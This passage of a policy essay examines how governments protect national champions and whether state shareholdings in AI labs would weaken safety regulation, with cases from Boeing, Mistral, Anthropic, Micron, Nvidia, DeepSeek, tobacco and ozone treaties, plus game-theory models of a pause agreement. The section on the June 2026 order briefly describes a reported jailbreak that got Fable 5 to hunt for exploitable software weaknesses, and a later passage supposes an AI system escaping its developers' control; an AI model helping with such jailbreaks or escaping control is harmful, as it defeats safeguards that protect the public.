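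The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and many other countries had already done so.

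The FAA's failures were only partly favours to Boeing. American prosecutors said that two of the company's pilots had misled the agency about the software, and the agency could not assess features it did not know about. But Congress had spent years encouraging the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers, partly so that American aircraft would reach the market faster. In December 2022, after the crashes, Congress also exempted two new versions of the MAX from a deadline for installing a modern cockpit alert system.

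A private champion can therefore receive light inspections, help certify its own products and be exempted from a safety law. Politicians had enough reason to help Boeing because it had jobs in many states, a large export business and a foreign competitor with government shareholders.

### Mistral and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the best test so far of whether a European government will weaken AI rules to protect a domestic lab. The European Commission's 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT, mainly regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their products. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, bring in independent experts and register their models.

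During the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to regulating AI models themselves. Their joint paper of November 2023 argued that the risks came from how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses instead. It proposed that developers follow a code of conduct and publish a model card, a short description of what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first.

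Mistral had lobbied for much the same approach. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the law should cover products, not the models underneath them. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. He warned that the law could kill the company, and helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 business leaders opposed Parliament's text.

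The French state already had a financial interest in Mistral through Bpifrance, which took part in the company's first funding round in June 2023, five months before the joint paper. But that round valued Mistral at about €240 million, so even a 10% stake would have been worth about €24 million, too little to matter to the French budget. President Emmanuel Macron gave a broader reason in December 2023, when he warned that Europe would end up regulating technology it no longer produced.

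France had taken a different position in the first half of 2022, before Mistral existed. While chairing the talks between national governments, it proposed some obligations for developers of general-purpose AI. Mistral was founded in April 2023, and Bpifrance bought a stake two months later. Because France gained a champion and a stake in it at almost the same time, it is impossible to tell from the change in its position which of them mattered.

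Germany and Italy signed the same paper as France, even though Germany's leading model developer, Aleph Alpha, had mostly private investors and Italy had no lab of similar standing. A government could therefore oppose binding rules without owning shares in a developer, but a state shareholding may have made France more determined.

The opposition achieved only part of what it wanted. Under the final law, agreed in December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Probably only one or two models had passed that threshold at the time, and none was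 Mistral's. Mistral also benefited from an exemption that frees many open models from some of the paperwork.

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of Parliament complained that France had defended Mistral as an independent European alternative to the American giants while the company was negotiating with one of them.

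France kept pressing for lighter regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron promised to simplify Europe's rules. That July, Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, though Mistral agreed to follow the EU's new code of practice for general-purpose models. In November 2025, France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the duties on high-risk uses. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027.

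That delay mostly helps companies that use AI in products and services, and does little for model developers such as Mistral. By the time Germany asked for it, Aleph Alpha had largely given up competing to build the best general models, so Germany was not protecting a frontier lab. Large industrial firms in both countries had complained about the cost of the rules, and their complaints probably mattered more than Bpifrance's shares.

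The AI Act also limits how far a government can protect a company it partly owns, because the European Commission's AI Office, not a national agency, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. France can try to change the law, but it cannot tell the office to ignore a violation by Mistral.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

The US government restricted two of its leading labs in June 2026 without owning shares in either. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The Commerce Department issued a formal order to Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the company released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

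The order barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, even inside the United States. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. Its other models stayed available.

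Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. This one would get Fable 5 to look for software weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The company replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do much the same.

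The Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order, which lasted 18 days, is strong evidence that a government will not always shield its national champions, because it kept two of the country's most advanced products from paying customers.

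Besides caution, the administration's dispute with Anthropic may have motivated the June order. In March the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, calling the government's campaign unlawful retaliation. But OpenAI had no comparable dispute and still had to limit GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic cannot explain both decisions.

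### Would a shareholder have done the same?

The direct cost of the Anthropic order would not have stopped a government with a 5% stake from issuing it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Even if the two models had brought in all of that, 18 days without them would have cost the company about $3.3 billion in revenue, and the government's 5% share would have been less than $170 million.

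The effect on Anthropic's value might have mattered more. The company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the month before, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. A government planning to sell shares after the listing would have had reason to avoid alarming investors. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order, writing that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". Taxpayers had no stake in the company, so she could easily dismiss its valuation.

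A shareholder government would probably still have acted if its security agencies had expected a serious attack. But it would have been more tempted to hold back in a doubtful case, and by Anthropic's account this was one. Officials might have quietly asked the company to fix the problem instead of issuing an order that made news around the world. That could have worked with less disruption, but the public would have learned less about the danger.

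Owning shares could also have helped the government find the problem earlier. Intel's executives brief the Commerce Department regularly, and a lab that did the same might have shown officials its safeguards before releasing a model. But a regulator can demand such briefings without owning shares if the law gives it the power.

If the government had owned part of OpenAI but not of Anthropic, the order would have looked like an attack on a competitor. Anthropic had already complained that an OpenAI model could do much the same things as Fable 5. Unless the government had published its tests and applied them equally to both companies, outsiders could not have told whether officials were protecting the country or the government's investment.

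### Who the regulator answers to

In the telecom data, the advantage of state ownership nearly disappeared where the regulator was well insulated from the government. For an AI lab, the regulator's independence would probably matter more than the exact size of the public stake. A government that owned 20% of a lab under a strict, independent regulator could do less harm to safety than one that owned nothing but let the lab inspect itself.

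The United States does poorly on this measure. The Commerce Department, which imposed and lifted the June order, answers to the president, and it already both tests AI models and owns shares in Intel. Giving any AI shares to the Treasury would separate the owner from the tester on paper, but the president can dismiss both secretaries. Even agencies that Congress designed to be independent have lost some freedom, because in February 2025 Trump ordered them to submit their important regulations to the White House for review.

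A promise not to interfere is also less believable from an owner, according to the Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulating Public vs. Private Operators*, a reference guide for utility regulators. The guide adds that financial incentives may work less well on state-owned firms. If a government owned half of a lab and fined it $1 billion, the government would bear $500 million of the fine itself. The lab's managers might also expect the government to make up the loss later. With a 5% stake, the government would bear only $50 million, so an ordinary fine would keep most of its deterrent effect.

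Several features in Edwards and Waverman's score could apply to an AI regulator. Congress could give the regulator's members fixed terms, fund it from fees on the labs, and have it report to Congress as well as the president. Congress could also require it to publish its reasons for approving or blocking a model, so that courts and competitors could check whether it treated every lab alike. The regulator might have to leave out details that would help an attacker.

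Cambini and Rondi (2010), in *Regulatory Independence and Political Interference*, found that European utilities invested more under independent regulators, while state ownership made no difference. Investors may have trusted an independent regulator not to change the rules after they had spent their money. The finding may reassure supporters of faster development who fear that such a regulator would discourage investment. Bijlsma, in *Independent agencies, political interference, and firm investment*, objected that governments choose whether to create independent regulators. Those that do may already treat investors well, in which case the regulators explain less of the extra investment.

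The regulator would need to be independent of the labs as well as of ministers. The FAA's administrator serves a fixed five-year term, but the agency still relied on Boeing's engineers to certify Boeing's aircraft. An AI regulator would need staff who could find a dangerous flaw without the developer's help, and it would have to recruit them on government pay from companies that offer many times more.

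## Standards and security reviews used against foreign competitors

A government that relaxes the rules for its own champion can also tighten them for the champion's foreign competitors. Trade agreements limit many tariffs, but a technical standard or a security review can be just as effective at keeping out a foreign product. Members of the World Trade Organization are supposed to base their technical rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, but they may depart from those standards for reasons such as national security. A government that wants to protect a company therefore has an incentive to call its rule a security measure, though some of these rules do serve a security purpose.

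Compulsory certification requires a company to pass a government-chosen test before it can sell its product. Requiring source code, the human-readable text of a program, lets inspectors look for hidden flaws, but a company may leave the market if it fears that competitors will see the code. An ownership condition excludes a foreign company even if its product is secure. A procurement ban stops public bodies, and sometimes state-owned companies, from buying the product. A government may also be able to delay a product without a formal rule. If an AI model sells steadily for twelve months before a better one replaces it, a six-month review costs the developer half its sales.

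### China's wireless standards

In late 2003 China announced that from 1 June 2004 all wireless networking equipment sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese encryption method. Most of the world used Wi-Fi, which had a different security standard. According to a case study from ANSI, which coordinates American standards, China gave the WAPI algorithm only to selected domestic manufacturers, including Huawei, ZTE and Legend (now Lenovo), and foreign companies would have had to work with one of them.

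China had a real reason to want better encryption, because researchers had broken Wi-Fi's original method in 2001. But engineers had nearly finished an international replacement, and China's algorithm was secret, so outsiders could not easily check it for mistakes.

Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each said they would stop selling affected products in China when the WAPI rule took effect, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019). Three members of President Bush's cabinet also wrote to Beijing. At trade talks on 21 April 2004, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely and to work on fitting WAPI into international standards, according to The Register's *China agrees to drop WAPI wireless sec spec* (2004). InternetNews' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline* reported that China also promised not to favour any technology for third-generation (3G) mobile networks.

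China proposed WAPI, its wireless security standard, as an international standard. When the proposal stalled, the Chinese delegation blamed "international monopoly forces", according to China Daily (2005). Regulators later revived WAPI through phone licences. The first iPhone officially sold in China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and later models supported both WAPI and Wi-Fi.

China favoured TD-SCDMA, a standard developed largely by the state-owned company Datang, despite its promise about 3G. The government issued no 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G service began, and the delay gave TD-SCDMA's developers time to improve it. The government then assigned standards to the country's three operators, all of them state-controlled. *China Telecom has a greater 3G burden than China Mobile* reported that China Mobile received TD-SCDMA, while China Unicom and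 China Telecom received the two established foreign standards.

The head of China Mobile admitted that TD-SCDMA was "a few years behind" its competitors because of problems with handsets, according to Fierce Network's *How far will China go to make TD-SCDMA a success*. In November 2011 China Mobile had two-thirds of China's mobile subscribers but only 40% of the country's 3G subscribers, according to a summary of Business Week's *China Mobile Pays a Price for Being First* (2012). The company's 3G subscribers numbered about 47 million, or 7% of its customers, and many of them used fixed-line handsets that carried no data.

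China Mobile had spent an estimated 200 billion yuan (about $32 billion) on TD-SCDMA by the end of 2014, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). By then the company was moving its customers to 4G. The money was not a total loss, because the company had gained experience that helped with the Chinese-backed version of 4G, which some foreign operators also adopted.

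Paul Denlinger, a consultant quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, believed the government gave China Mobile the weakest standard, TD-SCDMA, so that the two smaller operators could catch up. The Chinese state could impose TD-SCDMA because it owned China Mobile, just as Britain and France could get their national airlines to fly Concorde. WAPI, by contrast, depended on the cooperation of foreign chipmakers, who refused.

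### The Micron review

On 31 March 2023 China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron, an American manufacturer of memory chips. Seven weeks later it said that Micron's products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no details, as Asia Times' *China fails Micron in security review* (2023) noted. The United States had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and blacklisted Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese competitor of Micron, that December.

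Chinese memory makers were too small to replace Micron quickly. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) had about 1% of the world market for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and YMTC had 4.5% of the market for NAND, which keeps data when the power is off, according to The China Project's *China bans Micron*. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* expected South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix to gain first. Any benefit to CXMT and YMTC would take longer. Both had large state investors, including the city of Hefei in CXMT's case.

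In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered, according to The Express Tribune's *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025). Mainland China's share of Micron's revenue fell from 14% in 2023 to 7.1% in 2025, according to figures relayed by Chinascope (2025). That drop exaggerates the damage because Micron's total revenue more than doubled over the same period, from $15.5 billion to $37.4 billion. These figures imply that its sales in mainland China rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion.

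### Nvidia and the Chinese data centres

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden access to the H20, a weaker AI chip it had designed to satisfy American export rules. Nvidia denied that any existed. Officials then asked Alibaba and ByteDance to explain why they were buying the H20 instead of Chinese chips, according to Thubron in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*.

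That November, Reuters reported that new Chinese data centres receiving state money could no longer use foreign AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel their orders. As Thubron notes, most data centres in China have received some state funding, so the ban could affect many companies that are not state-owned. Reuters' sources did not know whether the ban applied nationwide.

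The H200 case gives the clearest evidence of Chinese protection, because the American government had approved the chip's sale. In January 2026 Chinese officials told companies to pause purchases, then said they would approve purchases only in special cases, such as university research, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). The officials had also considered requiring buyers to purchase a certain number of Chinese chips with each order. Chinese companies had ordered about two million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).

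In May the Chinese government stopped imports of an Nvidia gaming chip that AI developers had been using as a substitute. It was also drafting a five-year, 2 trillion yuan plan for a national network of data centres, according to *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*, a June article in The Decoder that cited Bloomberg. State-owned companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres.

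Nvidia shipped 44% fewer AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, which left it with 34% of the market. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, which gave it 28%, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). American export controls caused some of this change, but these figures don't measure how much.

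Protecting a national champion in one industry can hold back a champion in another. China's restrictions on Nvidia, for example, probably slowed its own AI labs. An analyst cited by BGR estimated that about 60% of the leading Chinese models depended on Nvidia hardware, and The Decoder reported that Chinese chips were good enough to run models but not to train large ones. The government accepted slower AI development, at least for a time, to give its chipmakers more customers.

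### European cloud certificates

European governments have argued for years about whether a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and storage, must be European to count as fully secure. In December 2019 the European Commission asked the EU's cybersecurity agency to prepare a common certificate, called EUCS. Euronews reported that France wanted to exclude non-European companies from the most secure systems, as its national certificate, SecNumCloud, already does. SecNumCloud limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Oceans Apart* (2023) reports that a 2023 draft of EUCS required a provider at the highest level to have its global headquarters in an EU country.

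The security argument is more legal than technical. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored on European servers. France's data protection regulator, CNIL, therefore argues in *Cloud* that the certificate should protect the most sensitive personal data from foreign laws. Encryption can reduce this risk, but a provider that processes data usually needs it in readable form.

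According to EUISS, the EU's foreign-policy research institute, seven EU countries, including the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland, objected in 2022 that the ownership condition in the EU's draft cyber certification scheme brought politics into a technical matter, while Germany, Italy and Spain sided with France in supporting it. A later draft dropped the condition. France then held up that draft's adoption in April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cyber certification scheme postponed once again*, and the EU had still not adopted the scheme in June 2026.

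That month the Commission proposed putting the ownership conditions into a separate law for cloud services bought by public bodies. The table shows the proposed law's four levels as described in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | What a foreign-owned provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep customers' data and its own infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Also keep all operating staff in the EU, submit foreign software components to source-code audits, and block foreign governments' access to data |
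| 3 | Come from a country the Commission has recognised as safe and open to EU providers |
| 4 | Nothing would be enough |

The Commission expects about 10% of public-sector uses to need the highest levels. ICLE, a law and economics research centre critical of the proposal, thinks that share may grow. Level 4 alone would cover about 1% of uses, according to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*.

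The proposal also has an openly commercial purpose. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and three foreign companies now hold over 70% of it, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission also warned that a foreign government could interrupt a service. Nine days later, the American order against Anthropic cut Europeans off from two of the company's models.

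### Huawei and DeepSeek

The United States and several allies have restricted Huawei, the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment, because they fear that the Chinese government could use its equipment to spy or to shut networks down. Britain investigated this risk most openly. From 2010, security-cleared engineers examined Huawei's source code at a centre in Banbury that the company paid for. The centre's oversight board published reports of serious defects but did not think the Chinese state had caused them. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, and British experts were no longer confident that they could assess its future products.

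The European Commission wants similar powers for the whole EU. Under a January 2026 proposal, it could name high-risk suppliers, and operators would have to remove their equipment from mobile networks, according to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026). These suppliers also could not obtain an EU cybersecurity certificate, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Major Cybersecurity Package To Strengthen EU Cyber Resilience* (2026), so they would lose one way of showing that their products are safe.

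On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek's models from civilian agencies' systems. Business Standard's *US bans Chinese AI firm DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reported that the order also covers products other companies built with those models. The department's main worry was that users' data would reach servers in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it. The department also said the models might contain malicious code.

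Concern about data reaching China does not justify such a broad ban. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an agency could run one on its own computers without sending anything to China. The downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws, however, and nobody yet knows how to rule them out in a large model.

The timing suggests that diplomacy affected the decision too. In June, unnamed sources said the administration was putting off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid angering Beijing, according to Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). According to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026), the department dated its order 26 July but did not publish it for nearly three months.

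### A test for disguised protection

Four questions help distinguish protectionism from security policy. Does the rule also apply to domestic companies? Has the government published its evidence? Could a foreign company comply by changing its product? Does a state-owned company benefit? The table applies these questions to Micron and DeepSeek.

| Question | China's review of Micron | The American order on DeepSeek |
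|---|---|---|
| Does it bind domestic firms? | The review law does, but the ban named only Micron | The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates |
| Is the evidence public? | No | Partly: the reasons are public, and outside researchers found flaws in DeepSeek's phone app |
| Could the firm comply? | No, because it did not know what to fix | Hardly, because the order covers even copies run in America |
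| Does a state-owned firm benefit? | Probably in time, through the state's holdings in CXMT and YMTC | No, as the federal government owns no part of the American labs |

The Micron review looks more like protection, mainly because evidence is missing. But China has used the same review law against Didi, a domestic ride-hailing company, so the law itself is not a pretence. Likewise, the United States had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk months before it banned DeepSeek, so an American company can lose government customers in a similar way.

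It can be hard to tell whether a government is using a security rule to protect domestic companies. The government may have good evidence of a threat that it cannot publish without exposing a spy. It can also write a rule that applies to every company but that only domestic ones can meet, as France did with its shareholding limits for cloud providers. And a rule that benefits a state-owned company may still be justified, because excluding a foreign supplier that poses a real threat usually leaves more business for domestic ones.

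Whether foreign companies can comply with a standard is often the most useful sign of whether it is being used against them. Level 2 of the European Commission's cloud proposal is demanding, but an American provider could meet it by reorganising its European business. To meet level 4, it would have to give up control.

### Does it matter who owns the champion?

Governments have used these methods for companies with and without state shareholders.

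| Restriction | Companies likely to gain | State shareholdings |
|---|---|---|
| WAPI | Huawei, ZTE and Legend | In ZTE and Legend |
| TD-SCDMA | Datang and other Chinese equipment makers | In Datang and several others |
| Micron ban | Samsung and SK Hynix, later CXMT and YMTC | Mainly in the two Chinese firms |
| Limits on Nvidia | Huawei and Alibaba | None in Huawei, which says its employees own it |
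| European cloud rules | OVHcloud, Orange and Thales | In Orange and Thales |
| Huawei bans | Ericsson and Nokia | A small Finnish one in Nokia |
| DeepSeek order | American AI labs | None held by the federal government |

Huawei has probably gained more than any other company from China's limits on Nvidia, although the state is not known to own it. The American campaign against Huawei is stronger evidence that such restrictions don't depend on state ownership, because the United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment to protect. That security dispute led Attorney General William Barr to suggest in February 2020 that the United States buy control of Nokia or Ericsson, directly or through private companies. The White House rejected the idea.

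The excluded company's ownership also seems to matter little. The United States restricted Huawei as well as ZTE, whose largest shareholder has state owners. It banned DeepSeek in an order that described the company as privately owned, a month after a state fund had bought less than 1% of it. American officials cared more about the Chinese government's legal power over the companies than about its shares in them.

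State ownership of customers had a clearer effect. China Mobile had to deploy TD-SCDMA. A market researcher quoted by JW Insights expected state-owned companies to be the first to stop buying Micron's chips. In January 2026, state-owned companies were still barred from buying the H200, even when China seemed ready to let private companies buy it. A government that owned telephone companies or data centres could therefore guarantee sales to an AI lab without owning any of the lab. Private buyers have more freedom, but Alibaba and ByteDance found that it was limited.

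### What closed markets do to a race

A protected home market gives a national champion money for research. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of a $67 billion Chinese AI chip market in 2030, according to Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, a Romanian report based on the *Financial Times*. Their sales that year would be about $58 billion.

Guaranteed sales might also make a race less dangerous. In the earlier two-state example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose each state's lab also has a protected home market worth 10 whether it wins or loses. Each state then values winning at 110 instead of 100 and a rival's win at 30 instead of 20, so enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.73 and the probability of disaster falls from 37.5% to about 31%. But guaranteed sales, like a government rescue, could keep a weak lab in the race.

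Retaliation works against any calming effect. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that after the DeepSeek order, China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that seriously harmed Chinese interests. A government has more reason to want to win if each ban makes it more certain that a rival's success would shut out its own companies. But the fear of retaliation can also restrain governments. It reportedly delayed the American blacklist in June, and American pressure ended the WAPI requirement before it took effect.

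Shared safety standards are harder to agree on when companies and governments suspect that a standard is meant to exclude them. A dispute over ownership conditions has kept Europe without a common cloud security certificate for almost seven years, although much of the draft concerned ordinary technical precautions. Agence Europe reported that 26 European industry groups asked governments in 2024 to adopt the version without those conditions. An AI safety certificate could provoke the same resistance if it required foreign labs to hand over their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copied the weights could run the model.

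Governments may also stop accepting one another's tests. Business Standard reported that Chinese laboratories tested 82% of electronics for the American market in 2025, and that the US communications regulator had scheduled a vote for 29 October 2026 on barring them from this work. If governments treated AI evaluations the same way, a developer would have to repeat its tests in every large market or stay out of some markets.

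One advantage of repeated tests would be that a government has good reason to search hard for flaws in a rival's product. A foreign review of an AI model could find a danger that the developer's own government had overlooked, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel software. Other countries would be safer only if the reviewers published their findings, as Britain did with Huawei but China did not with Micron.

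## State ownership and an international agreement to pause

In a pause agreement, states agree to halt or slow the development of more capable AI, with some way to check compliance. Governments that do not trust each other's product tests will also struggle to believe promises to pause. State shareholdings could make such an agreement easier or harder to keep, depending on what the state would lose as an owner by stopping and how easily it could hide continued development.

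### How an owner could help

A government that controls a lab can have its directors stop a training run, which a 5% shareholder cannot do. But a government may not need shares to intervene. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models because of an order from a government that owned no shares in the company. Control would matter more in a halt lasting years, which would probably need new legislation in the United States and would face court challenges. A government with a majority stake could vote for directors who supported the halt, although other shareholders might sue, as Paisner did over Intel.

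A government that owns a lab may also know more about what happens inside it, which helps because a government can intend to comply with an agreement and still break it through firms it does not watch. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned for damaging the ozone layer, had been rising for several years. Later measurements traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam manufacturers using the gas illegally. Atmospheric measurements could not detect a secret training run in the same way, though a large one uses a lot of electricity, which might reveal it.

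State ownership would leave fewer private shareholders to compensate for a pause and less money behind the lobbying against it. Suppose a pause cut OpenAI's value of $1.25 trillion by 40%, or $500 billion. Other shareholders would lose $475 billion if the government held 5% of the shares, and $250 billion if it held half. But the public would bear the rest. A 40% fall in the value of Senator Sanders's fund would cut a yearly payment of $1,000 to $600, so nearly every voter would notice what the pause cost.

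Finally, a state that owned a data centre could let foreign inspectors in without asking anyone else. Inspectors can also enter private sites if the law provides for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they visit privately owned chemical plants, and American officials can obtain a warrant if a company refuses to admit them.

### How an owner could cheat

A government that owns an AI lab gives up income and prestige when it pauses the lab's work. It also has to inspect itself, and any violation its inspectors found could embarrass their own ministers. The lab could also use state secrecy to keep foreign inspectors out.

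In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and secretly developed biological weapons. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. A private company can keep secrets too, but it has outside shareholders, auditors and employees who can leave for a competitor.

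### When keeping the promise pays

Game theory can combine these effects. Suppose two states decide each period whether to keep a pause. Each receives c per period while both comply. A state that cheats while the other complies receives d. Once the cheating is discovered, the agreement ends permanently, both states race, and each receives p per period. Cheating is tempting and racing is worse than a pause, so d > c > p. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today.

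A state that always complies receives a total worth c/(1 − δ). One that cheats receives d once and p from then on, which is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

The right-hand side is the least patience that will sustain the pause.

| Case | c | d | p | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Cheating wins a larger prize | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.60 |
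| Inspection cuts the prize | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The pause costs the state more | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |

State ownership can raise or lower the threshold. If the state's shares would soar when its lab secretly pulled ahead, that raises d, the payoff from cheating. Income lost during the pause lowers c, the payoff from complying. Both effects make the agreement harder to keep. A state that opens its data centres to inspectors lowers d, because it would have less time to profit from cheating before it was caught.

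Whether a state keeps the agreement depends partly on how long its cheating would go undetected. If detection takes T years, the state compares δ^T with the threshold. In the starting case, a government that values next year's payoff at 80% of this year's (δ = 0.8) would keep the agreement if cheating were discovered after three years (0.8³ is about 0.51), but not if it were discovered after four (0.8⁴ is about 0.41). Self-inspection is dangerous mainly because it can lengthen this delay.

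The formula assumes that a government can punish another for cheating. If cheating produced an AI system powerful enough to win the race permanently, a threat to resume the race would not deter it. But a government that expected such a system to escape its control would see little to gain from building one. If d is no larger than c, even a very impatient government complies. Governments' beliefs about the danger could therefore matter more for compliance than who owns the labs.

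### Tobacco

Governments negotiated the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, between 2000 and 2003. At the time, Japan's finance ministry owned about two-thirds of Japan Tobacco, the country's only cigarette manufacturer. The ministry also regulated the industry under a law meant to promote its development and secure tax revenue.

*Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006) traces Japan's proposals through the negotiating documents and finds that Japan pressed for optional wording that left each country to decide how much to do, and got much of what it wanted. The final text has many such compromises. For example, health warnings should cover at least half of the main faces of a cigarette packet, but countries have to require only 30%. Because the duties were weak, Japan could join without having to do much. It ratified the treaty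 in 2004, before most countries, and initially chose the 30% minimum.

China's conflict of interest was more direct. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates tobacco and is in practice the same organisation as China National Tobacco Corporation, which makes nearly all the country's cigarettes. Its officials took part in the negotiations and looked for ways to soften the text. At a treaty meeting in 2008, a Chinese delegate objected to picture warnings, saying they would spoil packets showing famous Chinese landmarks. In 2024 the industry paid the state more than 1.5 trillion yuan, equal to about 7% of the revenue in the main government budget.

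Governments without tobacco companies resisted the treaty too. Representative Henry Waxman complained in 2001 that American delegates had asked for most of the deletions that Philip Morris, a private company, wanted. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but never ratified it. Germany, which had no state cigarette company, opposed a complete ban on advertising. Thailand's government owned the country's cigarette manufacturer but supported strong rules.

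Tobacco tax probably mattered more to Japan's government than its shares in Japan Tobacco did. The tax raised more than 2 trillion yen a year for national and local government, while the state's dividends from the company were at most about a hundredth of that. Ownership most clearly affected who wrote the national position. In China, the state-owned cigarette seller helped write the government's proposals, whereas Philip Morris had to lobby American officials.

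Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016), in *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, weigh the view that a state owner has a fundamental conflict of interest against the hope that it could run the industry to reduce smoking. Some evidence supports the hope. Gilmore, Fooks and McKee (2011), in *A review of the impacts of tobacco industry privatisation*, found that private owners tended to advertise more, charge less and lobby harder against health rules. A state monopoly may resist a treaty and still sell the harmful product less effectively than a private company would.

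### Ozone

The negotiations that led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 offer a closer comparison, because state-owned and private companies both made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain were private. Atochem in France belonged to the oil company Elf Aquitaine, in which the French state held a majority.

Britain and France both defended their producers. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the European Community had only capped its factories' capacity, at a level above their actual output. Each side then proposed its own policy worldwide. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Community's position largely followed its producers' wishes, and that company staff sat on some European delegations. He described Britain's ICI and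 France's Atochem as having the same kind of influence.

DuPont had led the industry's opposition in the early 1980s and cut back its research on substitutes. It began to support international limits in 1986. On 4 March 1988 its chairman still told three senators that the science did not justify stopping production. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel had reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced it would stop production. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that the company also expected regulation to create a market for its more expensive substitutes.

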